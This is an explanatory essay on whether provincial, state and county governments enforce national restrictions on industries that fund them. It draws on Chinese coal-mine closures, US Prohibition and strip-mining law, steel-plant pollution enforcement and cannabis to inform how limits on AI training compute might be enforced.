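# Do local governments enforce central restrictions on industries that fund them? The evidence, and what it means for limits on AI

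## What it means for a local government to enforce a central restriction

Coal once brought in 70 to 75 percent of government revenue in ten poor counties around Lüliang, in China's Shanxi province, according to *Bone and Blood* (2008), a study by the Hong Kong labor-rights group China Labour Bulletin. In August 2005 the central government ordered local governments across China to close every mine that failed to obtain a safety license.

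In many countries, the national government bans, caps or licenses an industry but has too few inspectors of its own, so it leaves inspection to provinces, states, cities or counties, some of which depend on that industry for revenue. Researchers have long studied whether these local governments enforce the rules, in American states under federal law and at greater length in China, first with coal and later with cryptocurrency mining. The question has begun to matter for artificial intelligence because limits on AI development would fall on data centers, which now fund some local budgets. Here, such limits mean legal caps, licenses, pauses or shutdowns for the training of advanced models or for compute, the processing power that training needs. Direct evidence on AI is scarce, so most of what we can learn comes from older industries.

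A central restriction is a ban, cap, closure order or licensing rule that a national government or the European Union sets. Local government means any government below the national one, from a province or state down to a township. Under delegated enforcement, the center makes the rule and a lower government inspects, issues permits and punishes violations.

Delegation creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, needs another, the agent, to carry out its instructions, but the agent has other interests and better information. If Beijing could monitor every mine, an order with a penalty attached would probably be enough, even for a county that wanted to keep its mines open. Beijing's lack of information would do little harm if the county shared its aims. The problem arises when the government that wants the mines open also reports whether they have closed.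 The political scientist Shaoguang Wang, in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), observed that Chinese counties and townships responsible for regulating mine safety often behaved as if they operated the mines themselves.

### What the industry is worth, and to whom

Local dependence is the share of local government revenue, local jobs or local output that comes from the restricted industry. These three shares can differ a good deal from one another in the same county, and none measures every tie between officials and the industry.

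Tax and fee revenue is the most visible tie between local governments and the industries that fund them. Wang found that local governments short of cash used taxes from small mines to meet their running costs, including their own salaries. The Liangjiahe mine, where a coal-dust explosion killed 36 people in 2004, had paid its county more than two million yuan a year, almost 15 percent of the county's revenue. Shanxi province collected over 40 percent of its revenue from coal in 2011, according to Dialogue Earth's *Shanxi province saving the coal industry but sacrificing the environment*. Its coal taxes then fell by 11.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2013 as the market slumped, which means that obeying a closure order costs a government less revenue in a slump than in a boom.

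Caixin's *Coal-Mining City Admits It Can't Pay Salaries* (2018) describes the kind of outcome officials fear. Leiyang, a coal city in Hunan, failed to pay its civil servants on May 15, 2018, and blamed a shortage of funds after years of decline in coal-related industries. The city did not mention a closure order, but a county that expects one might end up in a similar position.

Industries that bring in revenue often provide jobs too, so it is hard to tell which of the two officials are trying to protect. In 2017 a subsidiary of China National Coal Group told the 4,000 workers at one mine that they would all lose their jobs by the end of the year, and KPBS (2017) reported that the closure would also wipe out the town's main source of revenue. Officials in such a town might fear losing the revenue or angering the miners, and the facts of the closure don't show which.

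Public ownership also gives a local government profits from an industry and direct control over it, which can make the government either less or more willing to enforce a restriction. Townships and villages owned many of the small mines that the center wanted to close. But the 1998 closure policy also aimed to relieve the larger state-owned mines by cutting output, according to *State Capacity in Contemporary China* (2007), and that year the center handed the last 94 of its key state mines to local government departments. A government that ran a big mine could therefore gain from the closure of its neighbors' small ones.

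Promotion creates a different incentive, which depends on what superiors measure. An official whose superiors reward growth has a reason to protect a mine even if it pays little tax. From 2004, governments at several levels set annual targets for accident deaths, and China Labour Bulletin argued that officials who stayed under the target could boast of it as an achievement. The targets gave officials a reason to make mines safer, but also a reason to hide deaths.

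Officials also profited personally from mines. Li Yizhong, who headed the national work-safety agency, said that they owned shares in mines, ran mines secretly or through relatives, sold approvals for bribes, and helped to hide illegal pits and fatal accidents. According to press reports, getting a mine's paperwork approved in Shanxi cost five million yuan. Yu Youjun, then the province's governor, said that an illegal mine might have seven or eight official backers. He estimated that more than 10,000 officials in the province were involved, which one industry insider thought too low.

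Studies must distinguish these ties because each calls for a different remedy. According to Brookings' *Review of The Political Economy of the Chinese Coal Industry*, the book by the historian Tim Wright separates the people who opposed closures by motive: owners defended their property, workers their jobs, and officials both government revenue and their own chances of enrichment. Suppose counties with a lot of coal close fewer mines. If they do so to protect revenue, a grant from the center could change the result. If officials are protecting their bribes, a grant to the county treasury would not replace what they lose, and the center would need to prosecute them.

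Figures on counties' dependence on coal are also hard to compare. China Labour Bulletin cites a survey of 100 coal counties in which coal made up about 40 percent of industrial output, while in the Lüliang counties it made up 70 to 75 percent of revenue. Because one figure measures output and the other revenue, we can't tell from them which counties depend more on coal. Revenue figures can be unreliable too. A former finance official told Caixin that Leiyang had fabricated its revenue data for years, especially for non-tax revenue. Invented revenue inflates the total, which makes coal's share look smaller than it is.

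### Ways of not enforcing

Open refusal is the simplest form of non-compliance and probably the rarest. Fujian province came close in 2005, when its vice governor warned that closing small mines would bring down the province's electricity network and told his subordinates to restructure the mines "in accordance with actual local conditions". By January 2006 Fujian had not closed a single mine or revoked a permit. More often officials resist quietly. Jamestown Foundation's *The Shanxi Coal Mine Blast and the Failure of Safety Governance* attributes this to fear of losing tax revenue and, often, personal gains.

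Delay is a less open way for local governments to avoid enforcing a restriction. The central government told provinces to close 5,243 substandard mines by the end of 2005, but most provinces moved so slowly that it extended the deadline by three months.

Compliance on paper means that reports or closures satisfy the central government while the restricted activity goes on. Fuyuan county, in Yunnan, had the Changyuan mine on its closure list for 2006. It left that mine running and instead closed one that had run out of coal 20 years earlier. In Hunan, after a fatal explosion, one township suspended a mine by locking up its lifting gear, and the owner sent the miners home, but neither did any of the safety work that the suspension was for. Elsewhere in the province, mines stopped work during the day and dug at night.

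A lenient permit makes the activity legal, so the operator has no need to hide it. The coal bureau of Ordos, in Inner Mongolia, raised the permitted capacity of the Rongsheng mine from 90,000 tonnes a year to 150,000 in January 2005 and to 300,000 that December, although the operator had made no technical improvements. On paper, the mine was now too large to belong to the class of small mines that faced closure.

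False data can hide any other failure to enforce a restriction, as well as the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. When an explosion killed 36 miners at the Jiajiabao mine in Shanxi, the operators moved 17 of the bodies to Inner Mongolia. The director of the county's coal bureau helped plan this, and the deputy head of the county approved it. More recently, in May 2026, an explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people. Local authorities at first played down the casualties, Foreign Policy reported, and the central government then took over the investigation.

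Because local governments can use such methods, their reports cannot measure enforcement. Fuyuan could truthfully report one closed mine, and a county that had closed the right mine would have sent in the same report. The counties with the most to lose from enforcement have the strongest reason to falsify, so a study that relied on their reports would tend to find that dependence on an industry does not weaken enforcement, and might even find that it strengthens it.

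Researchers need measures that the local government does not produce, and each of these can miss violations. Satellite images can show fresh pits, waste heaps and trucks, but they show much less of an underground mine that operates at night. Electricity use can reveal that a mine reported as closed still runs its pumps and hoists, but only if the operator has no generator and the county does not control the meter readings.

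Death counts are a useful measure, even though officials hide some deaths. China Labour Bulletin reports that 89 workplace accidents in 2006, which killed 204 people, were concealed or misreported. The average of just over two deaths per accident suggests that most concealed accidents are small and that counts of large disasters are more reliable. Wright's *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) concludes that false figures almost certainly could not account for all of the improvement in coal safety since 2003. It also credits economic development and changes in the labor market, so a fall in deaths does not by itself prove that local governments began to enforce safety rules.

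Later audits can reveal a lot, but they reach few places. Investigators learned of Fuyuan's substitution after an explosion at Changyuan killed 32 people, and of the Ordos permits after an explosion at Rongsheng killed 17. Nobody knows how many mines with the same kind of paperwork never exploded, so cases discovered after disasters can't be used to estimate how common cheating is.

### A decision rule

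A small piece of arithmetic helps to sort out when a local government will enforce. Suppose a county weighs two options. If it closes its mines, it suffers a local loss L and receives compensation T from the center, so it ends up with T − L. If it leaves them open, it loses nothing unless the center catches it. Call the chance of being caught p and the cost of being caught F. The expected result of leaving the mines open is then −p × F. Closing is the better choice when T − L is greater than −p × F, or, after moving the terms around, when

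p × F + T > L.

An invented example has L = 30, T = 10 and F = 50, in any unit. At p = 0.2, the left side is 10 + 10 = 20, which is less than 30, so the county does not enforce. At p = 0.5, it is 25 + 10 = 35, so the county enforces. The switch comes at p = 0.4. If the center cannot raise p above 0.2, it can still get the county to enforce by raising T above 20 or F above 100.

If F were 20 or less, no amount of inspection would be enough, because the left side would be at most 30 even at p = 1. Something similar was true of mine operators, who face a version of the same choice. Wang cites a collection of accident cases from 1997 to 2000 in which the largest fine was 50,000 yuan. A few years later, on China Labour Bulletin's figures, a mine that dug 30,000 tonnes a year could make a profit of three to six million yuan. Paying that fine every year would have taken less than 2% of the profit.

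Suppose the center pays compensation T as soon as a county reports a closure and never asks for the money back. A county that fakes the closure also receives T, so T no longer affects its choice, and it closes its mines only if p × F > L. With the same invented numbers and p = 0.5, p × F is 25 and L is 30, so the county that would have closed its mines fakes the closure instead. Compensation encourages enforcement only to the extent that someone checks closures before paying or recovers the money afterwards.

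The rule also treats the county as one person, but T goes into the treasury, L falls partly on miners and shopkeepers, and F may fall on a single official who loses his post. If that official owns a share of the mine, the county's accounts don't include his private L.

The model also leaves out residents, who may want the mine gone and whose complaints to higher levels raise p. Officials know this, and Shine's *Teachers suspended over mining complaints* reports that officials in Hengshan county, Shaanxi, suspended two teachers until the teachers' relatives stopped complaining to higher governments about illegal mines in which local officials reportedly had stakes. The model leaves out capacity too. Wang notes that a county's coal bureau in the 1990s typically had four or five inspectors, so a county that wanted to enforce the restriction might still have failed.

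The rule also leaves out officials' convictions. Fujian's vice governor may have sincerely believed that the lights would go out. In Mazhuang, a village near Xuzhou in eastern China, the mines closed although the village lost around four-fifths of its income. *Despite climate pledges, China struggles to break coal habit* (The Japan Times, 2018) quotes a local party official there as saying that this was "a national policy, and no one can resist it". A very large F would make Mazhuang fit the rule, but nobody measured F, and any outcome can be made to fit by choosing a suitable value. The rule explains a case only when there is evidence on p and F apart from the outcome itself.

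The central government may have conflicting goals. In January 2008, during China's worst fuel and transport crisis in five decades, President Hu Jintao went down a mine near Datong and urged the miners to work through the holidays and raise production, while putting safety first. A county official who heard both instructions could reasonably guess that nobody would punish him for leaving a mine open that winter.

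## American states and federal restrictions, 1920 to the present

American states have also declined to enforce national restrictions, and they can do so more openly than Chinese counties. The Eighteenth Amendment, in force from January 1920, banned the manufacture and sale of liquor nationwide and gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce it, but the federal government employed few agents and relied on the states for most of the policing.

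### Prohibition

Maryland was the only state that never passed a law to enforce Prohibition, according to Walsh's *The Rise and Fall of Prohibition in Baltimore, Maryland 1918-1933*, and opponents there regarded Prohibition as an infringement of states' rights. New York did pass an enforcement law, the Mullan-Gage Act, but its legislature voted to repeal it on May 4, 1923. Selling liquor in New York remained a federal crime, but according to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998), the repeal left the main burden of enforcement to about 250 federal agents instead of 25,000 state and local officers. This comparison overstates the loss somewhat, since the 25,000 officers also had other crimes to deal with. A newspaper report from the time, *Repeal of Enforcement Law Regarded as Signal Victory for 'Wet' Forces*, predicted that the cases would now go to federal courts and hopelessly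 congest them. At least one state had repealed its law before New York, and others did so later, including Montana in 1926 and Wisconsin in 1929.

Lost revenue is a poor explanation for New York's repeal of its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923. Governments did lose a lot of money when the saloons closed. Liquor taxes had supplied roughly 30 percent of federal revenue around 1910, before the modern income tax, and states and cities had collected license fees from saloons. But the amendment still banned sales, so repeal could save New York some police and court costs without bringing back the fees. Every other state that had licensed saloons also lost those fees, and most of them passed enforcement laws anyway.

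Local opinion fits the pattern of Prohibition enforcement better than revenue does, at least in Maryland, although nobody has separated the two motives with data from all the states. Private gain also played a part. American Heritage says that in much of New York the ban survived mainly as an excuse to collect graft, much as Chinese officials sold approvals to illegal mines. Revenue became a stronger argument during the Depression, when supporters of repealing the Eighteenth Amendment itself pointed out that governments could tax liquor again. The country repealed it in 1933.

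### The 1977 mining act

When Congress regulated strip mining, it planned for states that would not cooperate. Regulation had previously been up to the states, and Edgmon and Menzel, in *The Regulation of Coal Surface Mining in a Federal System*, describe standards that differed from state to state and, often, "timidity in enforcement". The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 set national standards for surface coal mines and for restoring the land afterwards, and created a federal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), in the Interior Department.

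OSMRE regulates a state's mines directly until the state shows it can run a program that meets all federal requirements. The state then gains "primacy", which means it issues permits, inspects mines and punishes violations, while OSMRE supervises and provides grants. OSMRE's *Regulating Active Coal Mines* lists 24 states with primacy and 12 with federal programs. Of those 12, only Tennessee has active mines.

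Nearly every coal state has chosen to do its own enforcement. States that want strict rules and states that want lenient ones both have reason to do this, because the alternative is federal inspectors they do not control. Some of these states have a lot of money at stake. West Virginia, for example, collected more than $676 million in taxes from the coal industry in 2008.

The federal government keeps some power to step in, as the Federal Register's *Rescission of the “Ten-Day Notices and Corrective Action for State Regulatory Program Issues” Rule* (2026) explains. If OSMRE has reason to believe that a mine is breaking the rules, it sends the state a "ten-day notice", and the state has that long to show that it has taken appropriate action or has good cause for not acting. If the state doesn't answer, or OSMRE disagrees with its answer, federal inspectors can visit the mine. OSMRE skips the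 notice when someone provides adequate proof of imminent danger of significant environmental harm and the state has failed to act.

If the Interior Secretary suspects that a state is failing to enforce its program, he must announce this publicly and hold a hearing in the state within 30 days. He must then take over enforcement and permits if he finds that violations result from the state's failure and the state has not shown that it is both able and willing to enforce the program.

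The federal government took over inspection and enforcement in Oklahoma from 1984 to 1987, which ended an outdated political system in the state's Department of Mines. Tennessee gave up its program by repealing its surface mining law in October 1984, and OSMRE's *Tennessee* dates federal regulation there from that repeal. The state has since considered resuming regulation, but under section 59-8-133 of the Tennessee Code, as published by FindLaw, any obligation to seek that authority ends if the responsible commissioner has not given the legislature's leaders a required notice by July 1, 2028. OSMRE also regulates Indian lands in Oklahoma because the courts upheld the boundaries of historical reservations there, for reasons unrelated to how well the state enforced the rules.

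Takeovers like Oklahoma's seem to be rare. States may enforce well enough because they fear losing their programs, or they may have learned that the federal government seldom wants the work. The number of ten-day notices suggests that federal willingness to step in varies a good deal. A 2024 rule stopped OSMRE from informally consulting state regulators before it issued a notice, and let citizens complain to OSMRE without also telling the state. At least 14 states, state agencies and attorneys general sued. OSMRE withdrew the rule in February 2026 and largely returned to its 2020 rule.

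Harvard EELP's *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework* (2026) reports that OSMRE issued notices in response to less than 17 percent of citizen complaints under the 2020 rule and more than 56 percent under the 2024 rule, although the underlying law was the same. The lower rate doesn't prove that OSMRE ignored violations, because some of the difference may come from weak complaints that could be settled by checking the state's records. But a state that knows most complaints won't lead to a notice has less to fear from the federal government. When it explained the 2026 rule, OSMRE also cited a presidential order that called coal critical to meeting electricity demand, including demand from AI data centers. Like the Chinese county officials who heard calls for both safety and more coal, state regulators could reasonably conclude that the central government's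 priorities had changed.

Macey, Baer and Drall, in *Too Liable To Regulate*, describe how fear of cleanup costs can make a state lenient toward coal operators. Operators must post a bond, usually guaranteed by an insurer, which the state can claim if they abandon a mine without restoring the land. One insurer, Indemnity National, underwrites about 70 percent of these bonds in West Virginia. When ERP Environmental Fund, a large operator it insured, laid off its workforce in 2020, state regulators declined to claim the bonds because they concluded that doing so would probably bankrupt the insurer. Macey and colleagues argue that regulators feared the state would then have to pay for the cleanup. By 2022 only 49 of the 472 mines that Indemnity insured produced more than a trivial amount of coal, so a mine that pays hardly any tax can still make a state reluctant to enforce.

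### What studies of coal states found

In the older studies, federal pressure seems to matter more than a state's own economy. Scicchitano, Hedge and Metz (1989), in *The States and Deregulation*, found that eastern states enforced the federal surface mining act less strictly than other states early in the Reagan administration. They stepped up enforcement later in the decade, after Congress, interest groups and others pressed for more federal oversight. *State implementation of the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977* concluded that weak federal oversight held back state enforcement, and that political, economic and administrative differences between states had little effect.

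More recent work does find an effect of the local industry. *The Industrial Organization of Regulatory Capture* (2026) compared enforcement actions across states and over time. States enforced less strictly as coal mining became more concentrated in a few firms and a few places, and as multistate companies came to dominate it. These variables don't measure how much a state depends on coal. A state could earn a lot from coal mined by hundreds of small companies, or little from coal mined by two large ones. The result is better evidence of the industry's ability to organize than of what the state stands to lose.

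A state might also enforce rules on mines leniently because it fears that companies will open their next mine elsewhere. Economists and political scientists call it a race to the bottom when states relax their rules one after another to compete for investment. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of the mining act to that of competing states only when their own enforcement was stricter. The theory predicts this asymmetry, because a state that is already more lenient than its competitors has no reason to change.

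Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* found the same asymmetry in both mining and air pollution enforcement over 35 years. The pattern in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. But an earlier paper by Konisky found little support for the theory, because states that should have been more vulnerable to competition were, overall, no more likely to relax enforcement in response to it. The longer period makes the newer result more persuasive but doesn't fully answer that objection. If fear of losing investment drives the pattern, it should be clearest in the states with the most to fear.

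All of these studies have to infer strictness from what state agencies do. An agency that issues few penalties may have lazy inspectors, or the mines it inspects may be clean. Comparing a state with itself over time helps somewhat because its geology doesn't change, but companies may learn to comply, and the agency will then look lenient.

### Steel plants and local jobs

The evidence on steel is more detailed because researchers could compare individual plants. When Bethlehem Steel decided to shut its plant in Lackawanna, New York, and put 7,300 people out of work, the city began planning to lay off police and firefighters. The company's $6 million in taxes had paid for half the city's budget.

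Deily and Gray (1989), in *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry*, asked whether air-pollution regulators went easier on plants whose closure would hurt their communities. They studied 49 plants with virtually all the capacity of the country's integrated steel industry (broadly, the large producers, as opposed to the small mills that melt scrap). The study covered 1977 to 1986, when new air-quality standards took effect while the industry was shrinking, and 21 of the plants closed by 1987. Deily and Gray used an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database to count the enforcement actions against each plant in each year, 9,316 in all. They classed a little under half as serious, such as inspections, notices of violation, emissions tests and penalties, and counting only those gave similar results.

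Regulators may leave a plant alone because it is about to close, but strict enforcement may also push a plant into closing. To deal with this, Deily and Gray first estimated each plant's chance of closing from characteristics such as its location, products, size and the age of its equipment. They then used that estimate, rather than the closure itself, to explain how many enforcement actions the plant faced. In this second stage, they also took into account the plant's emissions, whether its area met air-quality standards, the cost of bringing it into compliance and how much enforcement its state carried out that year.

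A plant whose chance of closing was ten percentage points higher faced 5 percent fewer enforcement actions, and a plant that was 10 percent larger relative to the local workforce faced 2.2 percent fewer. If the same relationship holds for bigger differences, a plant with twice the share of local jobs would face about 14 percent fewer actions, a modest reduction.

Plants in counties with high unemployment faced more enforcement on average, the opposite of what Deily and Gray expected. They suggest that these counties may have been more polluted or more populous, which would have made cleaner air there more valuable. But plants at risk of closing were treated leniently only where unemployment was above 7.2 percent. A 10 percent increase in expected enforcement raised a plant's chance of closing by 4.3 percentage points. The journal version, Deily and Gray (1991), used two equations instead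 of three and reported the same pattern for large employers and for plants likely to close.

A regulator may be lenient toward a failing plant for reasons other than concern for the town. Deily and Gray acknowledge that it may see no point in making a company spend millions on equipment for a plant that will soon shut, or may want to avoid bad publicity. Those reasons don't explain as well why large employers faced fewer actions even after the study accounted for their chance of closing. Political influence might explain it, and so might concern about jobs. The study measured jobs but not tax revenue, so it can't show whether Lackawanna's budget would have mattered separately from its 7,300 workers.

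The study also doesn't show which level of government was lenient. Deily and Gray use "EPA" to mean both the federal agency and the state agencies, and a footnote explains that the states did much of the enforcement under federal supervision. Because they counted federal and state actions together, their results don't show whether federal inspectors went easy on large employers or would have been stricter than state inspectors. The study also controls for each state's overall enforcement, so its results show how regulators treated one plant relative to others and would not reveal a state that went easy on all its steel plants.

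Gray and Deily (1996), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, followed 41 plants from 1980 to 1989. They again combined federal and state actions, but noted that state agencies did most of the enforcement. Large local employers again faced less enforcement. Plants that had experienced enforcement in the previous two years were more likely to comply, which suggests that leniency led to more violations. Companies with several plants in one state also faced less enforcement at each plant, which Gray and Deily thought might reflect political influence at the state level.

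Recentralization, which means moving approval, inspection or monitoring back to the center, might have reduced the leniency if it came mainly from the states. Squillace (1985), in *Cooperative Federalism Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act*, compared shared enforcement with direct federal regulation of coal mining and argued that the criticisms of direct regulation, though sometimes valid, did not justify abandoning it. However, a federal regulator may be just as worried about jobs as a state one. The changes in OSMRE's use of ten-day notices also show that federal enforcement can weaken without any change in the law, so recentralization helps only as long as the center is willing to enforce.

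### Why Washington can't order a state to enforce

The Supreme Court has since held that states have a constitutional right to make the choice New York made in 1923. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down part of a law that required states either to regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or to take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on prospective handgun buyers. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) extended the rule to a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress can't forbid a state to change its own laws any more than it can order a state to pass one.

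Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule. Congress can still ban an activity directly and have federal officers enforce the ban, and valid federal law still overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court limited this power, ruling that a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which pays for health care for the poor, was coercion.

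The mining act avoids the problem because a state may decline to run a program, and OSMRE then regulates the mines itself. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981).

In the earlier example, a Chinese county that left its mines open faced a penalty F if the central government caught it. Under this rule, an American state that openly declines to enforce a federal law faces no such penalty, so F is zero and Washington has to rely on grants or its own officers. If federal inspectors would close the mines anyway, the state can't prevent the local loss by refusing, and it may prefer to accept a federal grant and run the program itself. Without enough inspectors, the state has much less reason to accept. The same rule would protect a state that declined to enforce a federal limit on AI training, even if it had passed AI laws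 of its own.

### Cannabis

Cannabis is the clearest current case of states taxing sales that federal law prohibits. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 made cannabis illegal nationwide, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could ban even cannabis that patients grew at home for their own medical use. But state and local police have always made the great majority of cannabis arrests. When a state stops making them, the federal ban stays in force but few people are left to enforce it, much as happened in New York in 1923.

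Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalized recreational cannabis in 2012, and 24 states had done so by 2025. The Marijuana Policy Project, a group that campaigns for legalization, counted more than $4.4 billion in state tax revenue from recreational sales in 2024. That is well under 1 percent of all state tax revenue, a far smaller share than the coal counties around Lüliang got from coal.

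The order of events also makes it hard to argue that states stopped enforcing the ban because they depended on this revenue. Colorado had no recreational cannabis industry to protect in 2012, since legal shops opened only in 2014. The promise of revenue did help the legalization campaign, and the Colorado measure set aside the first $40 million a year from a new excise tax for building schools. Once the shops opened, the state stood to lose tax income, licensed businesses and jobs if it went back to enforcing the ban. Non-enforcement can therefore create local dependence. New York gained no such revenue in the 1920s because it could not tax bootleggers.

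The federal government has mostly tolerated state cannabis markets. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on matters such as sales to minors and trafficking across state lines, and largely to leave well-regulated state markets alone. Since late 2014, Congress has also barred the department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the 2013 guidance in January 2018, which left federal prosecutors free to bring cases against licensed shops. States let the shops stay open, and that same month Vermont became the first state to legalize recreational possession through its legislature rather than by popular vote.

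## The closure of small coal mines in China, 1998 to 2008

Unlike American states, Chinese counties have no right to leave the enforcement of a national ban to central officers. Yet when Beijing ordered local governments to close small coal mines, in 1998 and again in 2005, many reported progress while letting mines keep operating.

In 1983, when coal was short, the State Council (China's cabinet) passed legislation to promote small mines and told local coal departments to help them expand. Output from township and village mines rose from 100 million tons in 1980 to 300 million in 1986, according to *Toward a Sustainable Coal Sector in China* (2004), a study for ESMAP, an energy program of the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme. Output peaked in 1996 at 638 million tons, 46 percent of all the coal China mined. In 1998, the central government wanted local governments to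 close many of the mines they had helped to open.

### Who owned the mines, and whom they paid

Chinese statistics sort coal mines by owner. Until 1998 the central coal ministry ran the key state mines, which include most of the largest mines. Provinces, prefectures and counties ran the local state mines. The statistics count the rest, including private mines, as township and village mines.

In Xintai, a coal city in Shandong province, townships owned 19 of the 29 mines in 2003, and the city and its townships had invested jointly in seven more. Private companies could lease mines or run them under contract, but they couldn't own them. In Xiliangquan, a village in Shanxi's Qingxu county, the village director was also the director of the mine. In 2002 the mine produced 70,000 tons of coal at a cost of 70 yuan a ton and sold it for 90 yuan a ton, making a profit of about 1.4 million yuan. The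 money paid for new equipment and for the welfare of the village's 1,800 residents. The 153 miners were mainly farmers from other provinces, so if the mine had closed, the village would have lost this income, but most of the people who lost their jobs would have been outsiders.

Coal also paid for county governments. Mining and selling it provided 70 percent of tax revenue in Heshun, a poor county in Shanxi with 134,000 people, and 50 to 60 percent of local fiscal revenue in Xintai. These figures date from 2002 and 2003, after the first campaign, and ESMAP's researchers went to these places to study coal, so they don't describe an average county. Zhuang and Zhang, in *Natural resources, rent dependence, and public goods provision in China*, covered all 96 counties and county-level cities in Shanxi in 2007. Coal came from 69 of them. On average, the sales of local coal companies were worth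 20 percent of a county's economic output, and in one county they were worth 124 percent. (Sales can exceed output because they include the cost of materials and services that a mine buys from others.)

Counties had reason to prefer small mines to big state ones. A 1994 reform moved tax revenue up to the central government, and many provinces then kept more of the remainder for themselves and their prefectures, which left counties and townships short of money. A coal county could make up the shortfall with fees, some of which no higher government had approved. Zhuang and Zhang cite later estimates of 21 taxes and more than 88 fees, which together could take 25 to 35 percent of the price of coal. Companies owned by the central or provincial government paid their taxes and fees directly to that government. A ton of coal from a township mine therefore probably brought a county more revenue than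 a ton from a key state mine, and a policy that shifted sales to the state mines shifted revenue away from the county.

A county's economy could shrink sharply when its coal production fell. In 2006, serious accidents in Gujiao and Zuoyun, both in Shanxi, led to a fall of more than 40 percent in their coal production. Gujiao's economy shrank by 17 percent and Zuoyun's by 13 percent.

### The 1998 campaign

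One aim of the campaign was to make mining safer. In 2005, according to China Brief's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*, township and village mines produced 36 percent of China's coal and accounted for 74 percent of coal-mining deaths. Their death rate per ton was about five times that of other mines.

Beijing also wanted to rescue the key state mines, which were losing money at a time when China had more coal than it could sell. These mines paid for hospitals, schools and pensions, while small mines often ignored licensing, safety and environmental rules and could sell their coal for less.

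China planned to close about 25,800 coal mines, mainly township and village ones, by the middle of 2000 and to cut annual output by 250 million tons, about 40 percent of what township and village mines had produced in 1997. UNECE (2001), a document from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, dates the start of the campaign to 1997, while Tim Wright's *State Capacity in Contemporary China* dates the policy from 1998.

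The list of targets reflected both aims. It included mines with no license, mines with a license to dig but none to produce, and mines whose coal was high in sulfur and ash. It also included mines with both licenses that lay inside the area of a state mine and harmed its business, so a township could lose a legal mine for competing with a state mine.

Only these fully licensed mines qualified for compensation. Beijing left the amounts to the provinces. From 2016, by contrast, the central government would subsidize cuts in coal capacity. Jiangsu offered 10 yuan per ton of annual capacity. The Xiliangquan mine made a profit of 20 yuan per ton in 2002, so at that margin Jiangsu's offer would have replaced about six months of profit. Few provinces seem to have announced any compensation policy, let alone paid.

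State mines got much better terms. From 1999 the government approved the closure or bankruptcy of 65 of them, wrote off 9 billion yuan of their debt and expected to spend 13.6 billion yuan on subsidies by 2002. The subsidies would come to about 34,000 yuan for each of their workers and pensioners.

Closing mines without compensating their owners may also have made the remaining mines more dangerous, which would have worked against the campaign's first aim. ESMAP thought that owners who could lose everything had little reason to invest in improvements, and China Brief made the same argument about safety equipment.

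County agencies carried out the closures. According to ESMAP, they often had a conflict of interest, because closing township mines could protect a mine the county owned, but the county would also lose jobs, taxes and fees. In the decision rule, the compensation T was close to zero for most mines and the local loss L was large. The chance p that Beijing would catch a county depended largely on the county's own reports.

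By official figures, the campaign succeeded early. Officials reported 33,000 closures by the end of 1999, well above the target, and a cut of 300 million tons. By the end of 2000, the government said it had shut 46,000 of the 74,000 mines that had been operating in 1997. Then mines began to reopen. Hunan province had 2,933 small mines operating when its closure program ended in 1999. In May 2001 the national mine-safety agency found more than 4,000 there, which suggests that over 1,000 had resumed work within about a year and a half.

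That June, the central government suspended all small mines until they passed an inspection. In November, five explosions in one week killed nearly 100 miners in Shanxi, and the authorities stopped every small mine in the province.

Wright's 2007 article treats the campaign as a test of whether the central state could carry out its policies locally. He concluded that, "despite some success", the state struggled to overcome a coalition of local officials, mine bosses, workers and farmers who all depended on the mines in some way. ESMAP notes that township mines paid farmers for the use of their land and supplied cheap coal. Wright thought the state was especially weak when it tried to change who received economic rents, meaning income above what it takes to keep a business going. The campaign tried to move the rents from coal under villages to the state mines.

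His article, a case study of one national policy, explains well why resistance was so broad. It can't show how much of that resistance came from county officials' desire for revenue, because those officials had allies who wanted wages, profits or land payments.

### Coal missing from the official figures

Official figures show that small township and village mines produced 618 million tons of coal in 1997, 318 million in 1999 and 256 million in 2000. They also show that the output of key state mines hardly changed, so small mines accounted for nearly all of the fall in China's coal production.

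Local governments could easily report less coal than their mines produced, because the National Bureau of Statistics relied on branches that the provinces controlled, and those relied on lower-level branches. *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (Sinton, 2001) says that fewer than half a dozen people at the bureau compiled the energy statistics for the whole country. From 1999 to 2002, a central agency set an output quota for each coal-producing province, which the province divided among its prefectures, cities and large companies. Local governments that underreported coal could appear to meet both the quota and the closure target. China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* says that they underreported because they wanted to keep the tax revenue.

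Coal use is harder to hide than coal production. Sinton compared the two and found that the gap had generally been under 50 million tons before 1999. China then reported using 195 million tons more coal than it produced in 1999, and 175 million more in 2000. It also exported a net 99 million tons over the two years. Stockpiles could have covered roughly the exports, which leaves 370 million tons that must have come from somewhere else. Shanxi also used and shipped out some 93 million tons more in 1999 than it officially produced.

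Unreported mining is the most obvious explanation. Sinton calculated that if half of the closed mines had reopened and each dug a typical 8,000 tons a year, together they would have produced about 183 million tons, close to the size of the gap. He called this calculation hypothetical, and he suspected that the figures for coal use were too low. Reported energy use fell in the late 1990s while electricity use and the output of most energy-intensive products kept rising.

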